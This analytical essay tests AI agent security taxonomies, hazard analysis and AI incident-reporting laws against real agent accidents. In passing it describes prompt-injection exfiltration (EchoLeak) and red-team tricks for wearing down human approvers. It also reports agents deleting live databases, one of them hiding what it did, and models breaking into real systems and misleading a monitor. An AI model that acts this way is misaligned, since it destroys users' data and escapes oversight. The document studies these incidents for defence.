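In December 2025, OWASP published *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), a list of the main risks, coded ASI01 to ASI10. It illustrates six of the ten with a real event or a demonstration. Five of these examples are attacks, including EchoLeak, in which a crafted email could make Microsoft's Copilot send out a user's data. The only example without an attacker is the deletion at Replit.

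*Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) briefly defines each entry. Most of the definitions mention attackers, poisoned content or compromised agents, but two clearly allow for accidents. Identity and privilege abuse (ASI03) covers agents that gain access through "weak scoping" or inherited roles. Cascading failures (ASI08) can begin with "a single fault or malicious event". SC Media similarly reports that OWASP describes them as the amplification of an initial defect. In Sotiropoulos's example, one agent mistakes harmless traffic for an attack, and other agents respond by shutting down parts of the network.

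Summaries of the OWASP list word its categories differently, which affects which incidents fit. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* attributes tool misuse (ASI02) to "ambiguous prompts, over-privilege, or poisoned inputs", and only the last needs an attacker. Sotiropoulos's short definition refers to prompt manipulation and doesn't mention ambiguous prompts.

OWASP also has an older list, for applications built on language models in general, and one of its entries suits accidents better. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* defines excessive agency as a vulnerability that permits damaging actions "regardless of what is causing the LLM to malfunction". A harmless but badly written prompt can trigger it, as can prompt injection. OWASP gives three root causes:

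- excessive functionality, meaning tools or functions that the task doesn't need
- excessive permissions in the systems that the tools reach
- excessive autonomy, such as deleting documents without asking the user

In one of OWASP's examples, developers tried a plugin and replaced it but left it available to the agent, which is a small case of integration sprawl.

Excessive agency rose from sixth place to third in the 2026 edition of OWASP's top 10, behind prompt injection and sensitive information disclosure, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. OWASP (2026) tested its experts' views against thousands of real incidents for this edition. In OWASP's announcement, Michael Bargury of the security vendor Zenity said that the experts and the incident data agreed most clearly on excessive agency. However, he advised companies to limit what "a fooled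 agent" can reach, which still assumes that someone deceived the agent.

In the first version of Microsoft's *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems* (April 2025), Bryan, Severi and colleagues used failure mode and effects analysis, a safety engineering method in which engineers ask how a system could fail and what would follow. They define a security failure by its result, a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability, so a deletion counts as one whoever caused it. Their list includes "incorrect permissions", "insufficient isolation", "excessive agency" and "loss of data provenance", none of which requires an attacker.

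Bryan and colleagues are less helpful on why an agent might pursue the wrong purpose without an attacker, mentioning only problems with its data or model. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, likewise counts accidental harm as part of agent security in its *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), but attributes it to "misaligned agent actions". That wording has no obvious place for an accident in which the agent behaved sensibly in a badly arranged environment.

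Version 2.0 of Microsoft's taxonomy, from June 2026, moved further toward attacks. *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) adds seven categories, six of which involve an adversary or a compromised component. In the remaining category, an agent reveals details of how it works. This can happen just because someone asks, but Microsoft's concern is that attackers can use the answer.

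The additions came from a year of red teaming, in which Microsoft's staff attacked working systems to find weaknesses. Wang, Zhu and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon object that Microsoft's taxonomy lists anticipated failures rather than observed ones. Red teaming partly answers this objection because it produces observations, but most of them will be of attacks.

The names of MITRE's ATLAS and NIST's taxonomy both imply an attacker. ATLAS stands for Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems, and NIST's document is *Adversarial Machine Learning*, subtitled "A Taxonomy and Terminology of Attacks and Mitigations". ATLAS grew out of a 2020 project in which Microsoft, MITRE and 11 other organizations codified security failures in AI systems, according to Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025). The security vendor Trend Micro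 recognized the resulting gap, writing in *Rogue AI Part 4* that accidental risk "often stems from a weakness" rather than from an ATLAS technique or an OWASP vulnerability.

The Cloud Security Alliance's MAESTRO is a threat-modelling framework that a team uses to work out what could threaten its own system. NHIMG, a website about machine identities, groups it with OWASP's agentic list as addressing "the attack and risk surface" and assigns governance to a separate NIST framework. Two teams could model the same system differently, so MAESTRO, unlike a list, doesn't give a past incident one fixed label. Its chance of revealing a forgotten data feed probably depends on whether the team knew about the feed.

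### Five incidents

The table shows the test results for five incidents. Each cell lists the answers on fit, cause and control, in that order. A cell with a single "no" instead of three answers means that the incident doesn't fit at all. MAESTRO is missing because its results depend on the team using it.

| Incident | OWASP agentic Top 10 | OWASP excessive agency | Microsoft's failure modes | ATLAS and NIST |
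|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot's access to cached GitHub code | Doubtful, no, no | No | Yes, partly, no | No |
| Deletion at PocketOS | Yes, partly, yes | Yes, yes, yes | Yes, yes, yes | No |
| Deletion at Replit | Yes, no, partly | Yes, partly, yes | Yes, yes, yes | No |
| Kiro and the Cost Explorer outage | Yes, partly, partly | Yes, yes, partly | Yes, yes, partly | No |
| Anthropic's models on the open internet | Yes, no, partly | Yes, partly, partly | Yes, yes, partly | No |

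Excluding ATLAS and NIST leaves 15 cells. The incident fits the category in 13 of them, but the category fully identifies the organizational cause in only six and leads to a clearly effective control in only five. The five incidents are well-known cases, not a random sample, so these counts don't estimate how the schemes would perform on accidents in general.

#### The Copilot cache

The Copilot case is hard to place because Copilot read accurate copies of pages that it was allowed to read. OWASP's entry on memory and context poisoning (ASI06) concerns false or planted content, but these copies were out of date only about who should see them. Identity and privilege abuse is a little closer, but Copilot didn't need anyone's credentials to read the cache.

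Validating content before an agent stores it, as Sotiropoulos recommends, would not have helped, because the pages were public when Bing stored them. Excessive agency doesn't fit either, since Copilot took no damaging action. Another entry on OWASP's general list, sensitive information disclosure, would describe the result but not the cause.

Microsoft's "loss of data provenance" is the closest match, at least by name, because the copies had lost their connection to the owners' current settings. Microsoft also recommends tracking where the information in an agent's session came from. Tracking would have prevented the exposure only if a program had then checked GitHub to confirm that each page was still public.

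#### PocketOS

OWASP's category of excessive agency fits the PocketOS deletion very well. The token permitted far more than managing web domains, and Railway deleted the data without asking anyone to confirm. OWASP recommends human approval for such actions and notes that the approval step can be in the downstream system, here Railway's. An approval step there would have worked regardless of how the agent behaved.

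The agentic list is rated only "partly" for the cause because ASI03 covers the token's scope, but no entry clearly covers the lack of a delay or confirmation at Railway. An analyst might also reasonably code the incident as "rogue agent" (ASI10), because the agent went outside its task to find a credential. That label draws attention to monitoring the agent instead of narrowing the token's scope.

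#### Replit

OWASP classified the Replit deletion under ASI10. Sotiropoulos writes that the agent "hallucinated a self-generated maintenance task" and then concealed what it had done, but does not mention that the live app and the development work shared one database. The category may explain this omission. *OWASP ASI10*, a glossary entry by the vendor PointGuard AI, says the category depends on how an agent acts once it has gone wrong, regardless of what started the problem.

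In the ROGUE-AI replication of this incident, agents wiped the same kind of records by running an ordinary test. An analyst would probably code that as tool misuse, since the agents used a legitimate tool within their permissions. Deletions from the same shared database can therefore receive two different codes, depending on how the agent came to delete the data.

The control is rated "partly" because OWASP's general advice includes sandboxing and requiring approval for each action, either of which could have prevented the deletion. But the advice that best suits a rogue agent is to monitor its behavior for drift, and monitoring might have detected the problem only after the data was gone.

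"Excessive agency" describes only part of the cause. The agent needed permission to change the development database, which was also the live database, so removing that permission would have prevented the work as well as the harm. Microsoft's "insufficient isolation" describes the problem directly. Bryan and colleagues recommend restricting an agent to the parts of its environment it is meant to use, which is close to what Replit did when it separated the databases.

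#### Kiro

ASI03 fits the Kiro outage because AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the people using them. But ASI03 covers only part of the cause, since someone had also made it possible to skip a second person's approval. OWASP's "excessive agency" entry covers both excess permissions and missing approval. In Microsoft's list, "incorrect permissions" closely matches Amazon's explanation, "misconfigured access controls".

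Microsoft also lists "human-in-the-loop bypass". The name fits the skipped approval at AWS, but Microsoft's red-team findings describe an attacker getting around the approval step, for example by wearing people down with repeated requests. At AWS, the way around it apparently came from inside the company.

All three schemes get "partly" for the control because they recommend approval, which AWS already had. AWS probably needed a limit on who could switch off its approval steps, and someone following a list could easily mark "approval" as done without checking for that limit.

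#### Anthropic's hacking tests

Anthropic and Irregular had a similar problem. Both already believed that the test environment was closed. Sotiropoulos recommends sandboxing, and Bryan and colleagues recommend isolating the environment, but a recommendation to build a boundary may not prompt anyone to check that the boundary exists.

The "rogue agents" category fits the models' conduct but doesn't account for the open connection. OWASP's entry on unexpected code execution (ASI05) fits poorly because the models did not have to break out of anything to reach the internet. Excessive agency partly describes the cause, since the task didn't need internet access, but OWASP's examples mostly concern tools that somebody chose to give the agent, and neither company knew about this connection. Microsoft's taxonomy fits best because it includes both "insufficient isolation" and an effect called "impact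 outside intended environment", which can be "benign or adversarial".

ATLAS and NIST's taxonomy get a "no" in this case because they describe attacks on AI, whereas here AI models attacked ordinary computer systems. The "no" is less obvious than in the other cases because attacks did take place. The owners of those systems could use ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of intruders' techniques, to describe how the models got in, but it wouldn't explain why the test environment was connected to the internet.

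### What full coverage means

The Agent Incident Registry is a much larger test of whether incidents fit OWASP's agentic list. Kumar and colleagues excluded 36 of their 487 records, mostly failures of perception or planning in machines without generative AI, and gave each of the other 451 at least one code. These records averaged 2.14 codes each, and 350 had more than one. The registry has 92 records without an attacker, and at least 56 of them must have received a code, even if all 36 excluded records were among the 92.

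Kumar and colleagues caution against treating this result as strong support for the list, because "coverage is not independent validation". Of the records, 271 kept at least one code that a curator had already assigned. Another 175 got their codes only from written rules, and five from overrides. The rules relied partly on other labels in the registry, so the codes are not a separate check on those labels. The categories also overlap, which gives each incident several chances to fit.

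Some of the coverage also depends on how Kumar and colleagues interpret the list. In Sotiropoulos's short definition of human-agent trust exploitation (ASI09), attackers take advantage of a user's trust. The registry's rule requires only that a person relies too much on deceptive or incorrect output and then takes the harmful action. The incident at Meta, where an engineer followed an agent's bad advice, fits the registry's rule but not the short definition. Kumar and colleagues' interpretation is sensible, and OWASP's full entries may well support it, but a stricter reader would probably leave some records without a code.

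Full coverage also doesn't answer the second question. If Kumar and colleagues coded the wholesaler's accident, they would probably choose ASI02, because the assistant used a legitimate tool unsafely within its permissions. That code would be correct but would leave out the engineer who redirected the connection. A scheme can classify every incident by what the agent did without recording who left a permission or connection in place.

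Laxmipriya Ganesh Iyer, an independent researcher, makes a similar criticism in *Risk Architecture for AI-Native Engineering Teams* (2026). Iyer argues that taxonomies such as OWASP's classify "threats to a system" rather than "responsibilities within a team". Iyer also argues that policy frameworks set duties for a whole organization without explaining how an engineering manager should assign them. For example, a tool that an agent uses might change its behavior when nobody is responsible for noticing.

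Iyer proposes six groups of failures, one of them for unclear ownership. That group includes the case of Air Canada, whose chatbot invented a refund policy. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, but a tribunal held the airline liable.

However, Iyer puts the Replit deletion under "autonomy", as an irreversible action outside the agent's scope, and the shared database again goes unrecorded. Even a scheme about organizations can classify an incident mainly by what the agent did. Iyer's evidence is also limited because it comes from scoring modelled teams against invented scenarios. The main finding assumes that teams relying heavily on agents lack named owners for things such as the links between teams, and Iyer shows that the finding fails without this assumption.

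### In defense of attack taxonomies

MITRE and NIST set out to describe attacks, so leaving out accidents limits the scope of their taxonomies but isn't an error. Defenders have good reason to study attackers separately, because attackers look for ways around new safeguards, while a mislabelled connection stays mislabelled until someone fixes it.

A careful team can also use a taxonomy built mainly around attacks to identify possible accidents. Microsoft calls its taxonomy "a threat modeling tool, not a compliance checklist" and tells builders to ask whether and under what conditions each failure could occur in their system. A team at Replit that asked this about "insufficient isolation" could have found the shared database without imagining an attacker.

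Many controls work whether or not there is an attacker. If a token can only manage domains, neither a thief nor an agent acting by mistake can use it to delete a database. For excessive agency, OWASP recommends fewer tools, narrower functions, minimal permissions and human approval of high-impact actions. It also suggests limiting how many actions an agent can take in a given time, which won't prevent the first mistake but gives people a chance to notice before there are hundreds.

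Microsoft's advice on approval also applies to incidents without an attacker. Its red teams often got past human reviewers by exploiting their fatigue, or by taking a series of small steps that each seemed harmless. Microsoft now recommends stricter approval for actions that are harder to reverse or could do more damage, and splitting compound actions into their parts before asking for approval. Tired reviewers also approve mistakes, and the customer service agents exceeded their company's cap on compensation through a series of small steps.

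However, some security defenses don't prevent accidents that happen without an attacker. A filter that looks for planted instructions won't help when a clerk makes an ordinary request and the connection leads to the wrong system. Signing messages between agents verifies who sent an order number, but not whether the number is right.

A security measure occasionally makes an accident worse. Cloudflare's rapid releases, meant to keep up with attackers, also spread the oversized file. A slower release would have limited the accident but given attackers more time.

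Another argument for the existing lists is that a list of ten risks is short enough for people to read, while a taxonomy of organizational faults could grow without end. It might need entries for stale copies, mislabelled connections, shared databases, misplaced tokens and approval rules that people can skip. A single entry for "poor governance" would keep the taxonomy short, but nearly every incident would fit it, so it wouldn't help a company much in deciding what to fix first.

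This is a good argument against adding dozens of categories, but a company can record organizational causes without new ones by keeping OWASP's codes and adding a note to each incident on which arrangement allowed the harm and who was responsible for it. For the wholesaler, the note would be "test connection redirected to live orders in March, no end date, owner: integration team".

### Starting from losses

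Hazard analysis, a family of methods from safety engineering, starts from the losses people want to avoid, whether or not anyone is trying to cause them. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is the method most closely related to Leveson's theory that accidents are failures of control. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) describes its steps. Analysts first define the losses and the hazards that could lead to them. They then diagram the controllers, which can be people or programs, with the commands each one gives and the feedback it receives. For each command, they look for circumstances that would make it unsafe and scenarios that could lead to those circumstances. They turn the results into safety constraints, which are conditions the system must enforce.

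*From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) uses a checklist to find unsafe commands. An analyst asks what would happen if a command were missing, incorrect, mistimed, out of sequence, prolonged or stopped early.

For the wholesaler, the loss would be customers' orders, and the hazard would be a deletion that reaches the live order system. The controllers would include the clerk, the assistant and the engineer who maintains the connections. One of the engineer's commands redirects the test connection during a migration. Under "prolonged", the analyst would write that the redirection might continue after the migration ends. A suitable constraint would prevent the assistant from using the connection until someone has confirmed that it leads to the test system again. The analyst would then have identified the organizational cause and a control without assuming an attacker or a fault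 in the model.

The result of a System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) depends on whether the analyst includes the engineer in the diagram. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) applies STPA to an agent that resolves calendar conflicts. In its example, a user books an appointment to treat a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and accidentally reveals the appointment in an email to the user's colleagues. Doshi and colleagues point out that the leak involves no attacker.

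Doshi and colleagues start with the people affected and what each of them values. The user values privacy, so one possible loss is a leak of private information. The other attendees value timely news, so another is a late notification. They derive two requirements from these losses. The agent must leave private information out of its emails unless the user authorizes it, and it must promptly notify the other attendees whenever it changes an event. The second requirement is easy to miss when looking for attacks because it concerns something the agent might fail to do.

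A model might not follow such requirements reliably, so Doshi and colleagues turn them into exact rules. For example, each update to an event must be directly followed by one email to every attendee. They propose a program outside the agent that checks every tool call before it takes effect. It would block some actions, require others, allow safe ones automatically, and ask the user about the rest. The program would need labels showing which data is private and what each tool can do. They propose making these labels, which are optional in the Model Context Protocol, mandatory.

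They tested the idea in Alloy, a language for describing a system precisely enough that software can search for sequences of steps that violate a requirement. Without the rules, the software quickly found ways for private data to reach an outside email address. With the rules in place, it found none within the limits of the search, and the agent could still reschedule meetings.

This is strong evidence about the calendar model, but Doshi and colleagues had not yet built the checking program for real agents. In a real company, someone could mislabel a private appointment as public, and the program would then allow the leak. The example has no controller for the person who assigns the labels, so it could miss an organizational cause, as OWASP's codes can.

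Other researchers include such people in their diagrams. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* treats data scientists' changes to a model as commands that can be wrong or late. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to an AI tool that itself performs hazard analysis, with the on-call engineer as one of the controllers. The hazards it identifies include governing rules that change between runs and a report emailed while errors remain unresolved. It also identifies an attack in which someone tampers with the system's description to steer the analysis, so STPA can cover accidents and attacks together.

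STPA's main disadvantage is the amount of work it takes. According to *An LLM-Integrated Framework*, a small system with five components and 20 commands can produce 80 unsafe commands and 320 scenarios, or four unsafe commands per command and four scenarios per unsafe command. At the same ratios, if the wholesaler added a tool with three new commands, there would be another 12 unsafe commands and 48 scenarios to analyze. Someone would have to update the analysis every time a capability was added, or the diagram would gradually stop matching the system.

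Language models can help with the lists, and *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* found them effective at working through the checklist. A person still has to judge the results, and neither people nor models can analyze a connection they haven't been told about.

No published study seems to have tested whether STPA would have predicted any of the five incidents. Anthropic's analysts would probably have drawn the test environment without an internet connection, because they believed it had none. STPA would have required them to ask what feedback would correct that belief, and a good analyst might have noticed that there wasn't any. But the right question is easier to pick out after an accident, and an analyst working beforehand might have had hundreds of other scenarios to consider. The wholesaler could reduce the work by reserving STPA for commands that are hard to reverse, such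 as deleting orders, and using OWASP's shorter list for the rest.

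## Testing catastrophic-risk categories and incident-reporting laws

Security taxonomies mostly describe losses one company might suffer, such as a deleted database. Others classify the ways AI could kill many people or permanently damage society, and some recent laws require companies to report incidents that point to such harm. The same three questions, about fit, cause and control, apply to these taxonomies and laws.

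### Where the schemes put an organizational accident

Researchers often divide AI risks into misuse, where someone uses AI unethically, and accidents, where an AI system behaves in unintended ways. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) objected that both categories tend to direct attention to the last step before the harm. They proposed adding a structural perspective, which means also examining the incentives and surroundings that made that step likely.

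They illustrate this with a fatal 2018 crash involving one of Uber's self-driving cars. Commentators at first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had turned the brake off. The engineers feared that an overly sensitive brake would make the car look bad compared with competitors' cars. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly considering cutting the self-driving unit.

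The crash was an organizational accident in Reason's sense, and the structural perspective explains it much better than a faulty vision system does. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's remedies are less specific. Regulation, legal liability and shared international norms might have eased the pressure on Uber's engineers, but they wouldn't help a company discover that a brake is switched off.

The furniture wholesaler's deletion of live orders fits less well. The assistant did what the clerk asked, so it didn't behave in an unintended way, at least from its own position. Zwetsloot and Dafoe define structural risks as those that would stay about the same if one person or system behaved differently. But one engineer could have prevented the deletion by pointing the "test" connection back at the test system.

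Calling an accident "structural" can also hide who was responsible. In the LessWrong forum discussion *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, one commenter argued that negligent but unintended harm falls between accident and misuse. Rohin Shah replied that people call the Boeing 737 MAX incidents accidents and still blame Boeing, whereas "structural" suggests to him that no particular person or organization was in the wrong. By that reasoning, "accident" is the better word for most of the cases here, because somebody could usually have fixed the arrangement.

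Shah is also the first author of Google DeepMind's plan for preventing AI from significantly harming humanity. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, distinguish four areas of risk:

- **Misuse:** a user deliberately gets an AI system to cause harm.
- **Misalignment:** the system knowingly causes harm that its developer didn't intend.
- **Mistakes:** the system causes harm without knowing that it will.
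- **Structural risks:** harm arises among many people, organizations or AI systems, and changing any one of them would not have prevented it.

Shah and colleagues' example of a mistake is very close to an organizational accident. An agent running a power grid doesn't know that a transmission line needs maintenance, so it overloads the line and causes an outage. Presumably somebody knew about the line, but nobody had arranged to tell the agent. The wholesaler's deletion would be a mistake too. The PocketOS deletion is harder to classify, because the agent broke explicit rules and may therefore have been misaligned. Shah and colleagues accept that one incident can belong to several areas and recommend combining the safeguards for each.

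The category describes what information the system lacked, but not why it lacked it. Shah and colleagues also say little about the category, because they put both mistakes and structural risks outside the scope of their paper. For mistakes, they briefly suggest making AI more capable, keeping it out of situations with extreme stakes, introducing it in stages, and using a "shield", a program that checks each action before it takes effect. A shield would have helped the wholesaler only if it could independently find out where the connection led.

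Shah and colleagues leave out mistakes partly because their paper covers only the most severe harms, and they argue that ordinary safety engineering has already made it extremely unlikely that human mistakes will cause such harms. This seems reasonable. They also argue that where defenses against adversaries are needed, those defenses should be enough to prevent harm from mistakes. The ROGUE-AI replications give some reason to doubt this, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted untrusted text but still caused accidents. Those accidents did only small harm in a test environment, so they don't show that a mistake could be catastrophic.

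A 2023 overview by Hendrycks and others gives organizational failure a much more prominent place, listing "organizational risks" as one of four sources of catastrophe, alongside malicious use, AI races and rogue AIs. This category fits the cause of the wholesaler's accident, as do the proposed remedies, such as a stronger safety culture and internal audits. But the remedies are meant mainly for companies that develop advanced AI, so a wholesaler that buys an assistant would have to adapt them.

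*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) also treats organizational failure as a separate pathway. It mentions unsafe deployment choices and fragmented responsibility, which describe the wholesaler well.

The MIT AI Risk Repository, a database of risks collected from published frameworks, codes each risk by whether a human or an AI causes it, whether the harm is intentional, and whether it arises before or after the AI's deployment. Recording intent separately makes it easy to find harms that nobody intended. The code for the actor is less useful here because the engineer redirected the connection and the assistant deleted the orders. Coding only one of them leaves out part of the explanation, and the code "other" identifies neither.

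The International AI Safety Report 2026, which an international group of experts wrote for governments, divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. The wholesaler's accident would probably count as a malfunction, although every part of the system worked as its builders intended. It fits less well under systemic risks, which cover broad effects on society, such as changes in employment.

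Recommended safeguards tend to be fewer for harm that nobody intends. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) draws on many earlier schemes and lists measures for each type of risk. It lists six for intentional harm, including checking customers' identities and strengthening cybersecurity, but only two for unintentional harm: better accountability and analysis of what caused past incidents.

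Chin says more about accidents under another heading, "non-linear" risks. Chin connects these risks to Perrow's theory and recommends System-Theoretic Process Analysis. Chin also prefers the term "risk modeling" to "threat modeling", because "threat" implies that somebody is making one.

### Which accidents companies have to report

Reporting laws need narrower definitions than these schemes because a regulator must be able to determine whether a company broke the law. The table shows how four sets of rules apply to the break-ins by Anthropic's models during hacking tests and to the deletion at PocketOS. The answers are interpretations of the published rules and facts, and no court or regulator has confirmed them.

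| Rules | Who reports | Starting date | Anthropic's tests | PocketOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | January 2026 | Probably not | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models | January 2027 | No, too early | No, too early |
| Article 73 of the EU AI Act | Providers of high-risk AI systems | August 2026 or later | No | No |
| EU code for general-purpose AI | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | August 2025 | Possibly | Probably not |

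#### California

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). It applies to developers of frontier models, meaning general-purpose models whose training took more than 10^26 calculations. Anthropic almost certainly qualifies. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a developer has 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. There are four kinds:

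- Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, or changes or steals them, and this "results in death or bodily injury".
- There is "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk".
- There is "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury".
- A model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

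A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, evaded its developer's or user's control, or carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

PocketOS and Railway had no duty to report the deletion, because neither had trained the model. Any duty would have fallen on Anthropic, whose model the coding agent was using. But the deletion injured nobody, cost far less than $1 billion, and involved no deception of Anthropic, so it doesn't fit any of the four kinds of reportable incident.

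The break-ins during Anthropic's tests come closer to meeting the definition of catastrophic risk. The models attacked real computer systems, apparently without any person watching, which resembles the unsupervised cyberattack in the definition, but the damage was much too small to qualify. Anthropic had arguably also lost control of the models, but there is no sign that anyone was hurt.

The remaining category is deception. Mythos 5 wrote that its targets were probably simulated, and this reasoning misled a monitoring program when Anthropic later ran it on the transcript. The law excludes deception during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", but these tests measured hacking skill, so the exclusion probably doesn't apply. Even so, a report probably wasn't required, because Anthropic found no evidence that the model knew it was being misleading, and the monitor wasn't running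 during the tests. In the UK AI Security Institute's test, the same model deceived an outside software developer, but the law covers only deception of the company that developed the model.

Only the fourth kind of incident is reportable before anyone suffers harm. California's law can therefore give an early warning about a deceptive model, but not about a dangerous combination of integrations. Even an accident that injures someone might not be reportable. Suppose a hospital's assistant updates a medication list through a connection that leads to the wrong patient's record, and the patient becomes ill. The law doesn't define "loss of control", so it is unclear whether the term covers this accident, in which the assistant did what a nurse asked. The duty to report would also fall on the model's developer, which might never hear about the accident.

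A developer that files a report must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of the model. The developer doesn't have to explain who gave the model its access or which safeguard was missing. The law also exempts the reports from public records requests, so outside researchers can't use them to fill the gaps in the incident catalogues.

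#### New York

New York's law originally defined incidents more broadly. Under the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), a reportable "safety incident" included the "critical failure of any technical or administrative controls" and a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user". Either counted only if it provided "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage.

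The phrase "administrative controls" is the clearest reference to an organizational cause in any of these definitions. It could have covered the misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular about whether the test environment was closed. Under that version, Anthropic would probably have had to report the break-ins, since models with advanced hacking skills had reached real targets without anyone noticing. The PocketOS deletion fits the wording about autonomous behavior, but it is weak evidence of a risk to 100 people.

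The New York State Legislature's *A. 9449* then repealed this definition and adopted California's four kinds of incident almost word for word. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The law therefore covers none of the 2026 incidents. If the same incidents happened in 2027, they would probably be classified as they are under California's law.

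New York's deadline is much shorter, 72 hours after the developer determines, or has good reason to believe, that an incident has occurred. Anthropic had found three of its incidents by 24 July and published them on 30 July. If the incidents had been reportable, reporting them after six days would have met California's deadline but missed New York's.

There is a good case for the narrower definition. Agents probably make so many small errors that requiring companies to report them all would make the few important reports hard to find, and California's lawmakers also wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies. But both states justify their laws partly by the need to learn about "ongoing and emerging risks". A state could learn more about accidents by requiring reports of failed safeguards only when the agent had access to something important, such as a hospital or a power grid.

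#### The European Union

The incident-reporting rules in Article 73 of the EU's AI Act apply to "providers of high-risk AI systems" (European Commission, *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*, 2025). Providers must notify a national market surveillance authority, according to Latham & Watkins. The Commission wants the reports to give early warning of harmful patterns.

The EU AI Act's list of serious incidents is broader than California's. It includes death, serious harm to health and significant disruption of critical infrastructure, according to 2B Advice's *Serious AI incidents* (2025). The Act also covers serious harm to property or the environment. The hospital accident might therefore be reportable in Europe if the assistant counts as a high-risk system.

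Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, and neither a general coding agent nor a test of hacking skill is likely to be one. The incidents would fall outside it anyway, because they all happened before August 2026, when Article 73 was originally due to apply, according to the European Commission. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) records that the EU amended the Act on 8 July 2026. The proposal for that amendment would have deferred the main duties for high-risk systems by sixteen months, according to agentliability-eu (2026). If the final text kept that delay, those duties begin in December 2027.

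The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI fits Anthropic's case better because it covers models regardless of how they are used. It is voluntary, but it helps companies show that they meet duties that took effect under the Act in August 2025. According to Chin, the four risks it addresses are cyber offense, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The break-ins involved cyberattacks and arguably a loss of control, so of the four sets of rules, the code is the most likely to have required a report. Whether it did depends on whether the harm to the affected organizations was "serious", which the published facts don't establish. The harm at PocketOS probably wasn't, because Railway recovered all the data.

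### Could such an accident become a catastrophe?

These definitions leave out small accidents, which matters less if small accidents can't grow into large ones. For an accident like the wholesaler's to become a catastrophe, four conditions would probably have to hold together:

- The agent has authority over a system that many people need to survive or stay safe.
- It acts faster than anyone can intervene.
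- Many organizations share the component that fails.
- Nobody can undo the damage in time.

Chin reports that the EU's code uses some similar features to identify systemic risks, including high velocity, cascading effects, and harm that is difficult or impossible to reverse.

Extending the power grid example from Shah and colleagues shows how the conditions would combine. Suppose thirty grid operators use agents to balance the load on their lines, and all get maintenance data through the same supplier's connector. The supplier changes its data format, and the connector starts reading "needs repair" as "no fault". On a cold evening, the agents send more power through lines that can't carry it. If the lines merely switch themselves off, the operators can restore power within hours or days. If large transformers burn out across several regions, replacements may take far longer, and people who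 depend on heating or medical equipment could die.

In this invented example, nobody attacked the grid, and each agent made a sensible decision based on its data. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) similarly write in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* that a mistake in an AI-run electricity grid could cause a widespread blackout and bring society to a halt, but they don't report a case in which this happened.

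#### Evidence for each condition

The PocketOS agent and Knight Capital's software both did great damage before anyone stopped them, which is strong evidence that these accidents can happen quickly. But companies can add delays, as Railway did.

The evidence is also strong that a shared component can spread a failure widely. Cloudflare's oversized file disrupted many companies' websites at once, and a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed computers around the world. Neither accident involved an agent, but agents add new shared components, including models, connectors and tools. The iCloud replication showed that different products can still make the same mistake.

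Sharing a component matters even when it doesn't change the average number of failures. Suppose 1,000 organizations each have a 1% chance of a serious accident in a given year, so about ten accidents are expected. If the accidents are independent, the chance of 30 or more in one year is less than one in a million. If they all come from one shared component, there is a 1% chance that all 1,000 organizations fail together. The average is still ten, but other organizations can help ten affected organizations much more easily than a thousand.

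There is much less evidence that agents have authority over vital systems. The accidents described so far mostly affected databases, websites, money and email. A company that lets an agent change its customer records may still keep it away from machinery that could kill someone. Shah and colleagues consider severe harm from mistakes most plausible in military applications, where the stakes are extreme and competition might lead people to use AI despite the risks, and in research that produces a dangerous technology before anyone understands it.

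There is also no documented case of irreversible damage on a large scale. SaaStr, PocketOS and Cloudflare all recovered. Knight's loss of more than $460 million was permanent, but it was less than half of California's threshold for a catastrophe. Recovery isn't guaranteed, however, because backups can also fail, as TV4's did.

#### Why the conditions might come together

Growing autonomy could make the missing conditions more common. A company that finds an agent reliable has a reason to give it more important work and to stop requiring a person to approve each step. Competitors may then feel they have to do the same. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote Bob Work, who thought the United States would adopt autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did and gained an advantage by "operating at machine speed". Similar pressure led Uber's engineers to turn off a brake, even though no military rivalry was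 involved.

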